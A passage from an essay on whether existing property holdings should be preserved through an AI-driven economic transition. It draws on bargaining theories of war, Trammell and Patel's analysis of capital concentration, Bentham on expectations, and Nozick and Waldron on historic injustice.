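The countries may also disagree about who would win. Each knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and Fearon points out that each has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. Suppose the richer country thinks it would win 80 percent of the time, while the poorer one gives itself an even chance. They will hold out for 64 and 40, which add up to 104, so no split satisfies both. An AI programme may be especially hard for outsiders to judge, because software can improve without any visible change to the building that houses it.

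An advantage to striking first can also make peace impossible. Suppose the richer country wins 75 percent of the time if it attacks by surprise and 45 percent if its rival does. The richer country needs at least 60 to give up a surprise attack, but the poorer country needs at least 44, which leaves only 56. Fearon doubts that such an advantage is often large enough to cause a war by itself, but he thinks it makes other disputes more dangerous because it leaves less room for agreement.

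Perhaps only one country can control the first superintelligence, so control can't be divided. Powell replies to this kind of objection that two sides could always draw lots, with odds that match their chances of winning a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. They don't do this because no one can enforce the result. The loser would have no reason to stand aside while the winner built a machine that could dominate it.

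A promise to preserve holdings is especially hard to sustain when the holdings produce power. Powell finds the same commitment problem when states bargain over things that affect their future strength, such as the Golan Heights before the Six Day War of 1967. Data centres and chip factories also affect future strength. A promise to leave the two countries' 60 and 40 alone may last if they consist of houses and farms, but if the 60 consists of data centres, the promise protects the source of the richer country's growing advantage.

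The richer country might therefore do better to share power than to guarantee property. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away or limit some of its new strength, since this may prevent an attack. In the example, the richer country could share its AI models or accept limits on its computing power, so that its chance of winning rose only to 80 percent. It would then get at least 64 in peace, compared with 48 from a war.

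Growth could make the poorer country more patient. Suppose that total wealth will grow a thousandfold whoever wins, and war would still destroy a fifth of it. A country that cares only about its expected wealth will make the same choice as before, since every figure rises by the same factor. But a country that mostly wants to avoid poverty has a reason to wait, because the worst peace it would have to accept later, when it has a 10 percent chance of winning, is worth 8,000 units, while fighting now carries a 60 percent risk of ending up with nothing. Bostrom and colleagues think most people value additional wealth less as they get richer. If governments feel the same way, a country might accept a much smaller share in exchange for a high guaranteed minimum, provided that it trusts the guarantee.

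### Which date counts as "existing"

Anyone who promises to respect existing holdings has to name a date for measuring them, and fast growth makes the choice very important. Suppose one group owns 60 units of wealth in AI companies, which double in value every year, while everyone else owns 40 units that stay the same. The first group has 60 percent of all wealth today, 75 percent after one year, 86 percent after two and 92 percent after three, so it will want a later date than everyone else.

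An early date may be fairer to the others, but it can quickly become hard to enforce. Suppose the first group's chance of winning a fight equals its share of wealth, and a fight destroys a fifth of everything. After one year, fighting would give it an expected 60 percent of the total, the same as the original split. After two years, fighting would give it about 69 percent, so it would have no selfish reason to accept the original shares.

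Fixing claims as of a past date prevents people from rushing to buy things before the cutoff. But it would take away gains that people have since made lawfully, which is expropriation if they get nothing in return. A future date gives everyone time to grab what they can, as *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* warned. Governments often deal with a similar problem in taxation by making a change take effect on the day they announce it.

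The promise could instead take effect when a particular event occurs, such as the arrival of the first AI system that can do every job. People would then argue about whether it had happened, and a developer might hide a system or hurry its release to suit its own finances. Basing the promise on average holdings over several years would reduce the gain from buying assets at the last minute. People might also agree more easily on a date that everybody already regards as a turning point.

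Even after people agree on a date for fixing claims, they have to decide whether to preserve what each person owned or what it was worth. If an AI company's value grows a thousandfold afterwards, an owner who keeps her shares ends up with a thousand times as much as one who keeps only their value on that date. The market price on any date already includes investors' guesses about the transition, so there may be no price that reflects only the old economy.

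### Redistribution as the price of peace

People who own almost nothing gain very little from a promise to protect everyone's property. Suppose an elite owns 95 units and everyone else owns 5. A revolt would succeed 30 percent of the time and destroy 20 units, leaving the winner with the other 80. The majority can expect an average of 24 units from a revolt, so they would rather revolt than accept their 5. The elite can expect 56 units if there is a revolt, but would keep 76 if it handed over 19 to bring the majority up to 24. In this case, strictly defending existing holdings causes a conflict that redistribution would prevent.

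The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use similar reasoning to explain why elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave more people the vote. The poor can seriously threaten a revolution only at certain times, such as during an economic crisis. An elite that promises them money during the crisis can stop paying when it ends. The vote gives the poor a say over future taxes and is harder to take back, so an offer of the vote is more believable. Powell finds the same commitment problem in their work as in his account of war.

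Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly says that advanced economies built the welfare state to stave off socialist revolution. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he fears that AI could make ordinary people dispensable. Elites would then have an incentive to undo the reforms of the twentieth century and no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

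If robot guards in the example reduce a revolt's chance of success from 30 percent to 2 percent, a revolt is worth only 1.6 to the majority. That is less than the 5 they own, so the elite can stop paying them the other 19. The original holdings have become stable only because the majority can no longer threaten anyone. The majority can now hope for at most 21.6 in peace, but they could have expected 24 by revolting before the guards arrived. If they foresee this, they have the same reason to fight early as the poorer country did.

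But a majority can't decide to revolt the way a government can decide to go to war, because each person who joins takes the risk herself, while those who stay at home share the gains. In a democracy, voters could also get the 19 units much more easily by using their present power to set up institutions that will be hard to dismantle later, though the doubts already raised about a state that no longer needs its citizens would apply to these institutions too.

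The threat of revolution doesn't fully explain redistribution, since much of it goes to pensioners, whom nobody expects to revolt. Carvalho may therefore overestimate how quickly support would disappear.

A single bargain can both protect property and redistribute power, as when South Africa's white minority gave up political control in the 1990s and kept most of its property. Similarly, the elite in the example hands over 19 units of wealth and keeps the other 76. Both sides have to believe that the transfers will continue and that the majority won't later take the rest.

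### Soviet Russia and Japan

War Communism, in Soviet Russia from 1918 to 1921, shows what can happen when a government removes nearly all security of property. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry, banned most private trade and sent armed detachments to take grain from peasants. By the usual estimates, large-scale industry produced about a fifth as much in 1921 as in 1913. The grain harvest fell from about 80 million tonnes to less than 40 million, and famine killed around five million people. Peasants in Tambov province rose in 1920, and the sailors of Kronstadt, once among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters, rebelled in March 1921.

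Requisitioning can't explain the whole collapse. Russia had also been through a world war, a civil war and a blockade, and a severe drought hit the harvest of 1921. But peasants had little reason to grow grain that the state would take, and the Bolsheviks came to accept this. In March 1921 they replaced requisitioning with a tax, set at about 3.9 million tonnes of grain for the first year, down from the previous requisition quota of about 6.9 million. Peasants could sell whatever they had left after the tax. By 1926 the harvest had recovered to about 77 million tonnes, helped by peace and better weather.

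In 1921 the Soviet state announced in advance a limit on how much it would take from peasants, though it still owned all the land. This suggests that predictability can restore some of the incentive to produce even without full property rights. The limit lasted only as long as the government wanted it to, and at the end of the decade Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms.

The Russian civil war also shows why the date used to fix claims matters. Peasants seized landowners' estates in 1917 and 1918, so preserving the holdings of 1916 would have protected the landowners' claims, while preserving those of 1918 would have protected the peasants'. Many peasants hated the Bolshevik requisitions but feared that a victory for the anti-Bolshevik White armies would bring the landowners back. A promise to restore the estates would have reassured the landowners and given the peasants a reason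 to fight.

Japan's government instead paid off the class whose privileges it was abolishing. The samurai, hereditary warriors who served the country's lords, had long received stipends measured in rice. The imperial government that took power in 1868 inherited these payments, which used up roughly a third of its revenue in the early 1870s. In 1873 it introduced conscription, so it no longer needed the samurai as soldiers. Carvalho compares their fate to what AI might do to human workers, since the most skilled swordsmen were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles.

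In 1876 the government made the remaining stipend holders exchange their payments for bonds. About 313,000 people received bonds with a total face value of about 174 million yen. The 500 or so largest holders, mostly former lords, got an average of around 60,000 yen. About 262,000 lesser samurai got an average of 415 yen at 7 percent interest, which came to 29 yen a year, less than an ordinary labourer could earn.

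Samurai staged three small revolts in October 1876, and about 30,000 men joined the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877. The conscript army took until September to defeat them. More than 10,000 people died, and the war cost the government about 42 million yen, roughly a quarter of the value of the bonds.

Compensating the samurai did not prevent the Satsuma Rebellion, but it may have kept it small. Only about a tenth as many people joined as had received bonds. The former lords, who might have led a much larger revolt, had received the most money and stayed out. The rebels also had grievances that money could not settle. The government had banned them from wearing swords in public in 1876, before it made the exchange of stipends for bonds compulsory, and there had been an uprising in Saga in 1874.

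The timing doesn't fit the bargaining example very well. If the samurai had foreseen how weak they would become, they would have had reason to fight before the conscript army existed, when their chances were best. Most of them didn't, perhaps because they misjudged the new army or had no way to act together. The government also moved in stages. It taxed the stipends and offered a voluntary exchange in 1873, three years before it made the exchange compulsory, so the samurai never all faced losing everything on the same day. This fits Powell's finding that shifts in power are dangerous when they are sudden.

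The bonds also lost purchasing power. They paid fixed sums in yen, and the price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880, partly because the government had issued paper money to pay for the war. A samurai who had kept his bonds still had a right to every yen the government had promised him, but his interest bought about half as much rice.

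## Whether explosive growth undermines existing shares

The samurai who kept their bonds lost purchasing power because prices rose. If AI makes the economy grow explosively, an owner's share of total wealth could shrink even while her money buys more every year, because other fortunes grow much faster. Explosive growth also raises a moral problem about the fortunes that keep pace with the economy. Their owners built them in an economy that needed workers and grew by a few percent a year. The usual reasons for leaving such fortunes alone may not justify letting their owners keep the same share of a thousand times as much wealth.

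### Why accumulation used to limit itself

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns. In his account, only shocks such as wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel think his argument is wrong about the past but will probably hold in a fully automated future.

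They compare capital to water in a desert where a small group owns all the oases. An owner who digs another well earns more but slightly lowers the price the other owners get. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price falls so far that they earn less in total despite selling much more water, and everyone else gets water cheaply. Machines have been like water in this respect because they were of little use without enough workers to operate them.

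The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. In the simplest standard model, σ is constant, and the ratio of capital income to wages is proportional to capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. In the table, capital initially receives a third of all income.

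| Capital per worker | Capital share if σ = 0.5 | Capital share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 33% | 33% |
| Twice today's | 20% | 41% |
| A thousand times today's | 0.05% | 94% |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is below 1, accumulating capital reduces capital's share of income, which limits the inequality that accumulation causes. If σ is above 1, accumulation raises capital's share, as Piketty thought. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines do not easily replace workers, at least in the United States. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which would make little sense if labour weren't the bottleneck.

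Piketty's evidence for the opposite view is that capital's share of income dipped instead of rising when Britain and France had unusually little capital in the middle of the twentieth century. Trammell and Patel answer that both countries regulated capital heavily at the time. They also cite work suggesting that the pattern reverses once one excludes housing and treats depreciation and prices properly.

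Machines that can do every job, including building and running more machines, would push σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, above 1. The rich could then keep accumulating machines without driving down their own returns.

### Where the income would go

According to Trammell and Patel, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The wealth figure deserves some caution, because they originally put it at 0.83, based on a bank's report that has since gone offline. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise towards 0.75 as wages shrank to a negligible share of total income.

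They expect it to climb further, because the rich own more of the assets that automation will make productive. The Gini coefficient for shares in listed companies is probably well over 0.9. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of these shares, the poorest half own 1 percent, and 42 percent of Americans owned none in 2022. Young private companies built around AI may grow even faster, and fewer people own them.

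If everyone then saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, and no shocks occurred, income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people save different fractions of their income, and small differences compound over time.

Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and both earn 30 percent a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its returns, so its fortune grows by 27 percent a year. After 50 years the first family is about 3 times as rich as the second, and after 200 years it is 107 times as rich. The table gives the first family's lead at other rates of return.

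| Annual return | Lead after 50 years | Lead after 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 3.2 times | 107 times |
| 100% | 13 times | about 28,500 times |

A habit that barely matters at a 5 percent return determines who owns nearly everything when wealth doubles each year. The second family still gets much richer, since its fortune grows about 155,000-fold in 50 years at 27 percent a year. The figures for 200 years are arithmetic, not a forecast, because growth of 30 percent a year for that long would multiply wealth by more than 10²², and resources would probably run short well before then.

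Saving is also easier for the rich. At a 30 percent return, a family with $10 million receives $3 million a year, and can spend $100,000 while reinvesting 97 percent of it. A family with $100,000 receives $30,000 and may need to spend all of it. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason the rich save more, because the very rich also save more than the merely rich. Whatever the reason, they think most wealth would eventually belong to the families that start out richest, save the most, and take enough risk to keep growing without going bankrupt.

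Rich investors can also often get better returns. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and small savers mostly can't invest in those firms. One cause is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess. AI might reverse this trend by making such companies easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply. Trammell and Patel treat the outcome as open, though they think it very unlikely that the poor will ever get higher returns than the rich.

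### Whether latecomers could still catch up

People who start with nothing can get rich today by working, inventing something or founding a company. L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, worries that this will no longer be possible. Today, money is bad at buying talent. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX dominated it. An investor who could run a thousand AI copies of the best engineer would no longer need to find and recruit that engineer. People born without capital would then have no way to overtake those who had it, and the social order might stay fixed forever.

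Poor countries could also lose a way to catch up with rich ones. Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import machines and methods that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once workers add little to production. A country rich in oil or minerals might still gain, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries.

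Scott Alexander replied to L Rudolf L in Astral Codex Ten with eight reasons to doubt his argument. Some of these, such as the possibility that AI kills everyone, would not help latecomers. Alexander considers it fairly likely that governments will intervene, because voters who tolerate billionaires while capitalism drives growth may feel differently about billionaires who are immortal and no longer work.

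Another of Alexander's reasons is that families divide their fortunes. If a tycoon has four children, and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth. He doubts this will matter much, since some of the rich will have few children. High returns weaken the effect further. A fortune cut to a quarter takes about 47 years to recover at 3 percent a year, but little more than five years at 30 percent.

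Alexander also imagines that everybody receives a basic income of $50,000 and that investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of her income has $25 million a year later, while someone who had $1 billion has $1 trillion. She is much richer than her friends who spent everything, but the billionaire still has 40,000 times as much. People born after the boom would have less than either of them. Alexander suggests that the widest gap may be between generations rather than between today's rich and poor.

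Albrecht thinks workers may keep a significant share of income. He accepts that capital's share could rise a long way, but doubts that it would approach 100 percent. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital to grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers require. If savers want 3 percent a year and machines lose 30 percent of their value each year, mostly because better models come out, a new machine has to earn 33 percent of its value a year. Accumulation stops once another machine would earn less than that, perhaps when capital receives 70 or 80 percent of income.

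Rapid progress therefore makes machines more useful but obsolete sooner. Albrecht doesn't know which effect will be stronger. However, the 33 percent requirement lasts only as long as the technology keeps improving. He puts physical wear at about 5 percent a year, so without obsolescence the requirement would fall to about 8 percent. Scarce land or energy could stop accumulation even then, but most of the income machine owners lost might go to the owners of land and energy. Workers would gain only if their labour were scarce.

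Technology business writer Ben Thompson thinks people will still have paid work. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he points out that 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1 percent did two centuries later, with the rest finding better-paid work nobody had imagined. He expects people to keep wanting art, company and entertainment from other people, even if machines do these things perfectly. Trammell and Patel's definition of full automation allows for such jobs, as long as people don't spend an ever-growing share of their income on the human version.

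Thompson's examples are plausible, but workers could catch up only if their customers spent enough. In the compounding example, the family that ends up with nearly all the wealth buys nothing. If the richest owners reinvest most of their income, human singers and painters may live well and still fall further behind them.

### What owners had planned on

The economics leads into a moral argument. Trammell and Patel remark that once machines do the work, a government no longer has to let people keep much of what they earn in order to encourage hard work and enterprise. An older line of thought about people's expectations adds to this, and together they give a case against protecting shares:

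- (a) Unequal holdings deserve protection because they encourage effort, because people have built plans on them, and because those with less have a chance to catch up.
- (b) Full automation removes the need to encourage effort and the chance to catch up, so only the plans are left.
- (c) Owners' plans never included a thousandfold gain.
- (d) So a society can honour owners' plans without preserving their shares.

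The part about plans goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he argues that people, unlike animals, live partly in the future. A farmer plants trees because she expects to own the fruit. If a law takes the fruit away, she loses it and also suffers a separate harm, which Bentham calls the "pain of disappointed expectation".

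Bentham concluded that lawmakers should maintain whatever distribution they find, whether in America, where the farmer owned his land, or in Russia, where he was a slave. He thought equality should always give way when it conflicted with security. He argued that if a government redistributed property once, people would soon become unequal again, and it would have no reason not to redistribute a second time, so nobody would work or save.

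But Bentham's reasons give much less support to protecting a thousandfold gain. He lists four evils that follow when someone takes property: the owner goes without it, she suffers because she had built her life around it, she and her neighbours fear further losses, and people stop working because they may not keep what they produce. The last evil nearly disappears if nobody's work is needed, and an owner who never expected the gain hasn't built her life around it.

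Suppose an owner with 1 unit of wealth planned on it growing 5 percent a year for 30 years, to 4.3 units. Instead, all wealth grows a thousandfold and she has 1,000. With only 4.3, she could still do everything she had planned, as long as the things she wanted cost no more than before. If every owner had planned on the same return, honouring all their plans would take 0.43 percent of total wealth. Even if they had planned on 10 percent a year, it would take only about 1.7 percent.

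One of Bentham's examples seems to support the owner's claim. He imagines that somebody's slander stops a friend from giving him a present he didn't know about, and he counts this as an injury even though he expected nothing. By the same reasoning, taking an unexpected gain from the owner harms her. But Bentham calls this kind of harm merely negative. It consists of not having something one could have had, and people who own nothing suffer it too. The harm therefore gives the owner a reason to want the 1,000 units, but no better claim to them than those people have.

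Premise (c) is also becoming less true. It holds for someone who put money into a pension fund in 2005, but not for someone who reads Trammell and Patel's essay and invests in an AI company because she wants her descendants to own a noticeable part of the future. If (c) were true, nobody would have made such a plan. Other plans are about rank or control from the start. The founder of a family firm may have planned for her children to run it, and no amount of buying power would make up for their losing the controlling stake.

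Bentham thought a law should ideally come before people form the expectations it would disappoint. On that view, a government that wants to limit extreme gains should announce the limit early. OpenAI once set a similar limit by contract. According to Astral Codex Ten, investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and any further profit went to a non-profit. Someone who invested on those terms couldn't complain of losing a thousandfold gain. In December 2024, OpenAI announced plans for a different structure, and one investor said there was a lot of talk of removing the limit.

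### What counts as an expectation

The most serious objection to (c) is that people form expectations about rules as well as amounts. Someone who buys a lottery ticket expects to keep the prize if she wins, even though she doesn't expect to win, and a government that confiscated it would cheat her. Similarly, a shareholder who never predicted a thousandfold gain can say she always understood that any gain would be hers.

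This is a good objection, but it only partly supports the shareholder's claim. She also knew that governments change tax rates, and nobody promised her that the rules of 2005 would apply to an economy a thousand times as large. The lottery is different because its organisers set the prize and the rules in advance, and she bought her ticket on those terms.

Philosophers have tried to separate expectations that deserve protection from those that don't. John Rawls held that people are entitled to what the public rules of a just society lead them to expect. This doesn't settle whether shareholders' expectations deserve protection, because people disagree about whether the present rules are just, and whether rules that were just while everyone could work would still be just once not everyone can.

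Climate policy raises the same difficulty. Green (2019), in *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, asks whether governments should reduce the losses and gains from legal changes, and for whom. The standard examples are coal companies and miners. Both expected to carry on, so expectations alone don't explain why a miner who loses her only livelihood seems to have a stronger claim than a shareholder who loses part of a large portfolio.

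An argument from legitimate expectations can also be circular. Calling an expectation legitimate often means that the law ought to protect it, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. Green (2020), in *Legal transitions without legitimate expectations*, addresses changes in the law without relying on such expectations. If this approach is right, the shareholder needs another reason for keeping her 1,000 units.

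### Reasons to protect more than the plans

She could reject premise (a). Under Nozick's historical principle, her claim to what she honestly acquired doesn't depend on her being useful. As with the three owners, this supports her title but not her share, since nobody wrongs her if a new company outgrows hers. It doesn't support a guaranteed minimum either, because a person who loses everything through honest dealings has no claim on other people's property.

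Premise (b) also has a weakness, because someone still has to save even if automation removes the need to reward work. Trammell and Patel point out that saving would matter more than it does today, because growth would come from accumulating machines and a lower saving rate would slow it permanently. Owners who feared losing their capital might consume it instead.

This is a reason to let people keep the returns on what they save from now on, whoever they are. If a society redistributed ownership just before the transition and everyone believed it would never do so again, the new owners would have the same reason to save as the old ones, though they might be less patient. The difficulty, which Bentham raised, is that after one redistribution people will expect another.

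Investors can also say that they took a risk. Suppose an investor puts 1 unit into each of 100 AI companies. Ninety-nine fail and one returns 1,000 units, so she has made ten times her money. If the law had let her keep at most 50 units from any one company, she would have lost half her money and wouldn't have invested, so a fair rule has to take account of the failures.

But if she would have invested for the prospect of doubling her money, 200 units would have been enough, and the other 800 did not help start the companies. Her risk justifies a generous reward, well above the floor, but not necessarily her whole share. The same argument justifies even less for someone who inherited an index fund and never thought about AI.

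### Whether relative wealth matters

The case for redistributing shares also depends on having a reason to care about them. thezvi sees no such reason as long as everybody has plenty and can enjoy it in peace. Thompson asks in Stratechery whether it matters that you don't own the robots if they already give you everything you want. Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten, joking that even if a few oligarchs capture everything, the worst that can happen to you is owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, since Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth.

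All three defend the floor, but none gives the owner of a galaxy a right to keep it. Their position leaves shares alone mainly because redistributing them isn't worth the trouble. If the difference between a moon and a galaxy is too small to justify taking the galaxy away, it is also hard to see why its owner would suffer much from losing it.

Thompson partly undermines his own question, since he thinks people judge their lives by comparison with others and that social media has made them feel worse by showing them private jets and perfect beaches. If so, someone might be miserable about owning only a moon. He replies that human nature would then also preserve the demand for human company and work. He adds that spreading across galaxies might help, since people don't envy what they never see. Alexander similarly imagines the rich living together on their own worlds, a long starship journey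 from ordinary people.

The evidence on envy is less clear than Thompson suggests. thezvi cites a recent meta-analysis in *Nature* in which economic inequality was not associated with worse well-being or mental health. If that is right, it weakens the case against large shares. But researchers can study only the inequality that exists, and no country on record has come close to an income Gini of 0.95.

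In response to Trammell and Patel, the economist Tom Holden argued that people should care about unequal consumption, not unequal wealth. In the compounding example, the family that becomes 107 times richer never spends anything, so it lives worse than the other family. Trammell and Patel answer that people will eventually consume whatever they invest. Holden's objection also assumes that wealth is harmless until someone spends it, which is doubtful if owning companies gives people influence over governments.

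Some people want things that have no natural limit. A comment on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* says that people whose preferences are sensitive to scale will want as much power as they can get, and will want money where it buys power. A person who wants to be comfortable needs only a minimum amount of wealth, but someone who wants to fill as many planets as possible with happy people needs a share of the total, because twice the share lets her do about twice as much good.

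Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a further reason to care how many people hold the shares. Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. Each values a galaxy spent on her own private project, such as simulations of herself, a thousand times as much as a galaxy spent on something everyone cares about a little, such as new civilisations of flourishing people. Acting alone, each spends her galaxy on her private project and gets 1 point. If they all agree to spend their galaxies on the shared good, each gets a thousandth of a point from each of the million galaxies, or 1,000 points.

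Now suppose 100 people own the same million galaxies equally. Each gets 10,000 points from her private projects but would still get only 1,000 from the shared good, so they won't agree to fund it. In this example, an agreement benefits the owners only if there are more than 1,000 of them. In both cases, everybody else could have an excellent standard of living, but the galaxies would be used very differently.

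The calculation assumes that people's satisfaction rises in proportion to what they spend, and Forethought stresses that it may not. Under some other assumptions, spreading wealth more widely would reduce spending on shared goods. Each owner would also prefer to keep her own galaxy and let the others pay, so a government might have to tax them all. And the thing they valued might turn out to be worthless or cruel. Still, the example gives people who aren't bothered by envy or luxury a reason to oppose extreme concentration of wealth.

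A more familiar reason is political power, which matters even to people who care only about a minimum standard of living. If a few families own 99.9 percent of all wealth, a decent life for everyone else may cost them only 0.1 percent, but they decide whether to keep paying. Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people could keep some power because they could cause damage, even after nobody needs their work. A reader commented on the essay that engineered viruses would threaten people much more than they would threaten a government that ran on machines, and that such a government would have good reason to keep a dangerous population small.

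Guaranteeing a secure minimum may therefore require limiting the largest shares. That doesn't justify giving them to the state, because a government that owned everything would concentrate ownership even more. Trammell and Patel think the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy is presumably to spread power. Without that reason, the state might as well own all the capital and share out the proceeds. This supports private ownership spread across a very large number of people, but Americans' share ownership is not spread that widely now.

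## Whether past injustice undermines existing holdings

Much of the land and money people own today was at some point taken by force or fraud. Preserving existing holdings through the transition would also preserve the results of those wrongs. Owners who want a philosophical defense of their holdings often cite Robert Nozick's historical principle. But Nozick defended only holdings with no injustice in their history, and he admitted that actual holdings may not meet that condition.

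### What Nozick defended

In Nozick's theory, the principle of justice in acquisition governs how someone can come to own something unowned, for example by farming empty land. The principle of justice in transfer governs how a thing can pass to a new owner, by sale or gift, for example, but not by theft or fraud. A person is entitled to what she holds only if every step back to the first owner obeyed these two principles. If any step did not, a third principle, rectification, requires people to bring holdings closer to what they would have been without the wrong.

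Suppose three people own 70, 25 and 5 units, and the owner of 70 inherited 20 of hers from a grandfather who stole them from the family of the owner of 5. She has done nothing wrong, but she isn't entitled to those 20. If rectification means simply returning them, the three owners will hold 50, 25 and 25.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argues that if everyone had obeyed his principles of just acquisition and transfer, distributive justice would give no reason for more than a minimal state, one that protects people from force and fraud and enforces their contracts. This conclusion no longer follows once someone has broken those principles. Records of old wrongs are usually too poor to show who owes what to whom, so he considers a rule of thumb. If victims of injustice generally end up worse off, and the poorest people are the most likely to be victims or their descendants,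 a society might make its worst-off group as well off as possible. This is close to John Rawls's difference principle, which Nozick criticizes at length in the same book.

Nozick says this rule may well be implausible, but he thinks every society has to ask which rule best fits its history. Until a society has answered that question, he writes, nobody can use his theory to condemn any scheme of transfer payments there, unless it is clear that no past injustice could justify the scheme. He thinks introducing socialism "as the punishment for our sins" would go too far, but he accepts that past injustices might be great enough to require a more extensive state in the short run.

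This is a large concession, because a shareholder whose country has a history of slavery or conquest can't quote Nozick against a wealth tax until someone has shown that the tax isn't owed as rectification. The words "in the short run" limit the concession, since a society that had completed rectification would have to stop redistributing her wealth. Nozick never worked out how much rectification might be owed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he neither developed the book's views further nor answered its many critics.

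### The last waterhole

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992) that a holding can become just even though it began with a wrong. He calls this supersession. *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron 2004) repeats his main example. Several groups live on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. There is enough water for all, so group G may turn other people away. Then group F, out of greed, forces its way in and uses G's water while keeping its own to itself. Later a drought dries up every waterhole in the east of the plain except G's. F's members now need G's water too, so justice requires that they be allowed to keep using a share of it, even though the invasion was still wrong.

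Waldron had his own country, New Zealand, in mind. The British Crown bought 34 million acres of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu, the Māori tribe who lived there, for just over £14,750, or about a tenth of a penny an acre, and left them 35,000 acres. An official tribunal later found that the Crown had acted unconscionably, and Waldron doesn't dispute that. But the population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, the settlers' descendants are not going to leave, and modern farming and cities have transformed what the land can produce. He finds it unbelievable that justice requires the same division of land now as it did then. He thinks the Ngāi Tahu's descendants may be owed apologies and at least symbolic compensation, but he rejects the idea that the land should revert to them because it was theirs all along.

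This argument also applies to owners who acquired their property fairly. If a change in circumstances can make an unjust holding just, it can also end a just holder's exclusive claim. In the simplest version of the example, no group invades another. G acquired its waterhole fairly, but after the drought it is no longer entitled to exclude F, and it may have to ration its own members' water.

The transition could be that kind of change. Most people without much property live on their wages, so their ability to work corresponds to F's waterhole. While they can find work, an owner of capital can tell them to support themselves by working. Full automation may take that option away, and telling them to find a job would then be like sending F's members back to a dry waterhole.

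How much the owner then has to give up depends on how much the others need. G's members have to ration water because there is only just enough. After explosive growth, a decent living for everyone would take only a very small fraction of total wealth, so the waterhole argument supports a guaranteed minimum, even for people who owned nothing before, but not equal shares.

Nozick accepted a version of the same limit, which he took from John Locke: owning something must not leave other people worse off than if nobody had been able to claim it. By that test, the owner of a desert's last waterhole may not charge whatever he likes, but a researcher who invents a drug from common ingredients may, because other people would be no better off if he had never invented it. An AI company will say it resembles the researcher. This is plausible for its software, but less plausible for the land, minerals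 and energy its machines use, since other people could have used those themselves. Nozick didn't expect the limit to justify a larger state, but he was writing about an economy in which nearly everybody could find work.

### What survives a change of circumstances

Waldron's critics mostly accept the waterhole example but deny that it settles much. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that it shows only that unjust distributions can become just under certain limited conditions, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets them. The drought made F's members desperate, but a mining company or a rich farmer on formerly Aboriginal land is not in that position.

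Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, distinguishes restitution, which is the return of what the wrongdoer took, from reparation, which is whatever else the wrongdoer must do to make up for the injury, such as paying money or apologising. Someone who steals and wrecks a bicycle can't return it, but he still owes its owner something. In Waldron's example, a drought may prevent group G from getting back exclusive use of its waterhole, but group F may still owe G for the years of unjust use before the drought. Waldron also treats compensation for the original wrong as a separate question.

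On Harrison's account, if a third group makes up G's losses, G has been compensated, but F, the group that wronged G, still owes reparation. A government therefore could not settle the debt for a past injustice by giving the victims' descendants some of the profits of an AI company that had nothing to do with the wrong. The country or family that wronged their ancestors would still owe them an acknowledgement, and perhaps a payment of its own.

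Harrison also makes reparation depend on injury. If water were so plentiful that G's members flourished despite the invasion, F might deserve punishment but would owe them no direct redress. In a very rich future this could cancel many claims, because a person with a thousand times her present wealth may struggle to show an injury. She could reply that she would have had even more if nobody had robbed her ancestors, but she would then have to say what would have happened instead.

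Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, thinks redress should be based on the wrong itself and not on injury at all. One reason is the non-identity problem. If a government had not driven a family off its farm in 1860, the grandparents of someone alive today would probably never have met, so she would not exist, and it makes little sense to say that the expulsion left her worse off. But a wrong does not require an injury. For example, a man who sneaks into a stranger's house and sleeps in her bed while she is away has wronged her, even if she never finds out and nothing is missing. Claims based on such wrongs could remain valid after any amount of growth, but Lambrecht leaves open how large the redress should be.

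A more practical objection is that supersession rewards wrongdoers who hold out long enough. Waldron answers that his argument gives nobody a reason to tolerate an injustice today. If F is invading now, the others should stop it. But once the drought has come, he thinks it would be wrong to deny F's members water in order to discourage future invaders, just as it would be wrong to hang an innocent man to deter criminals.

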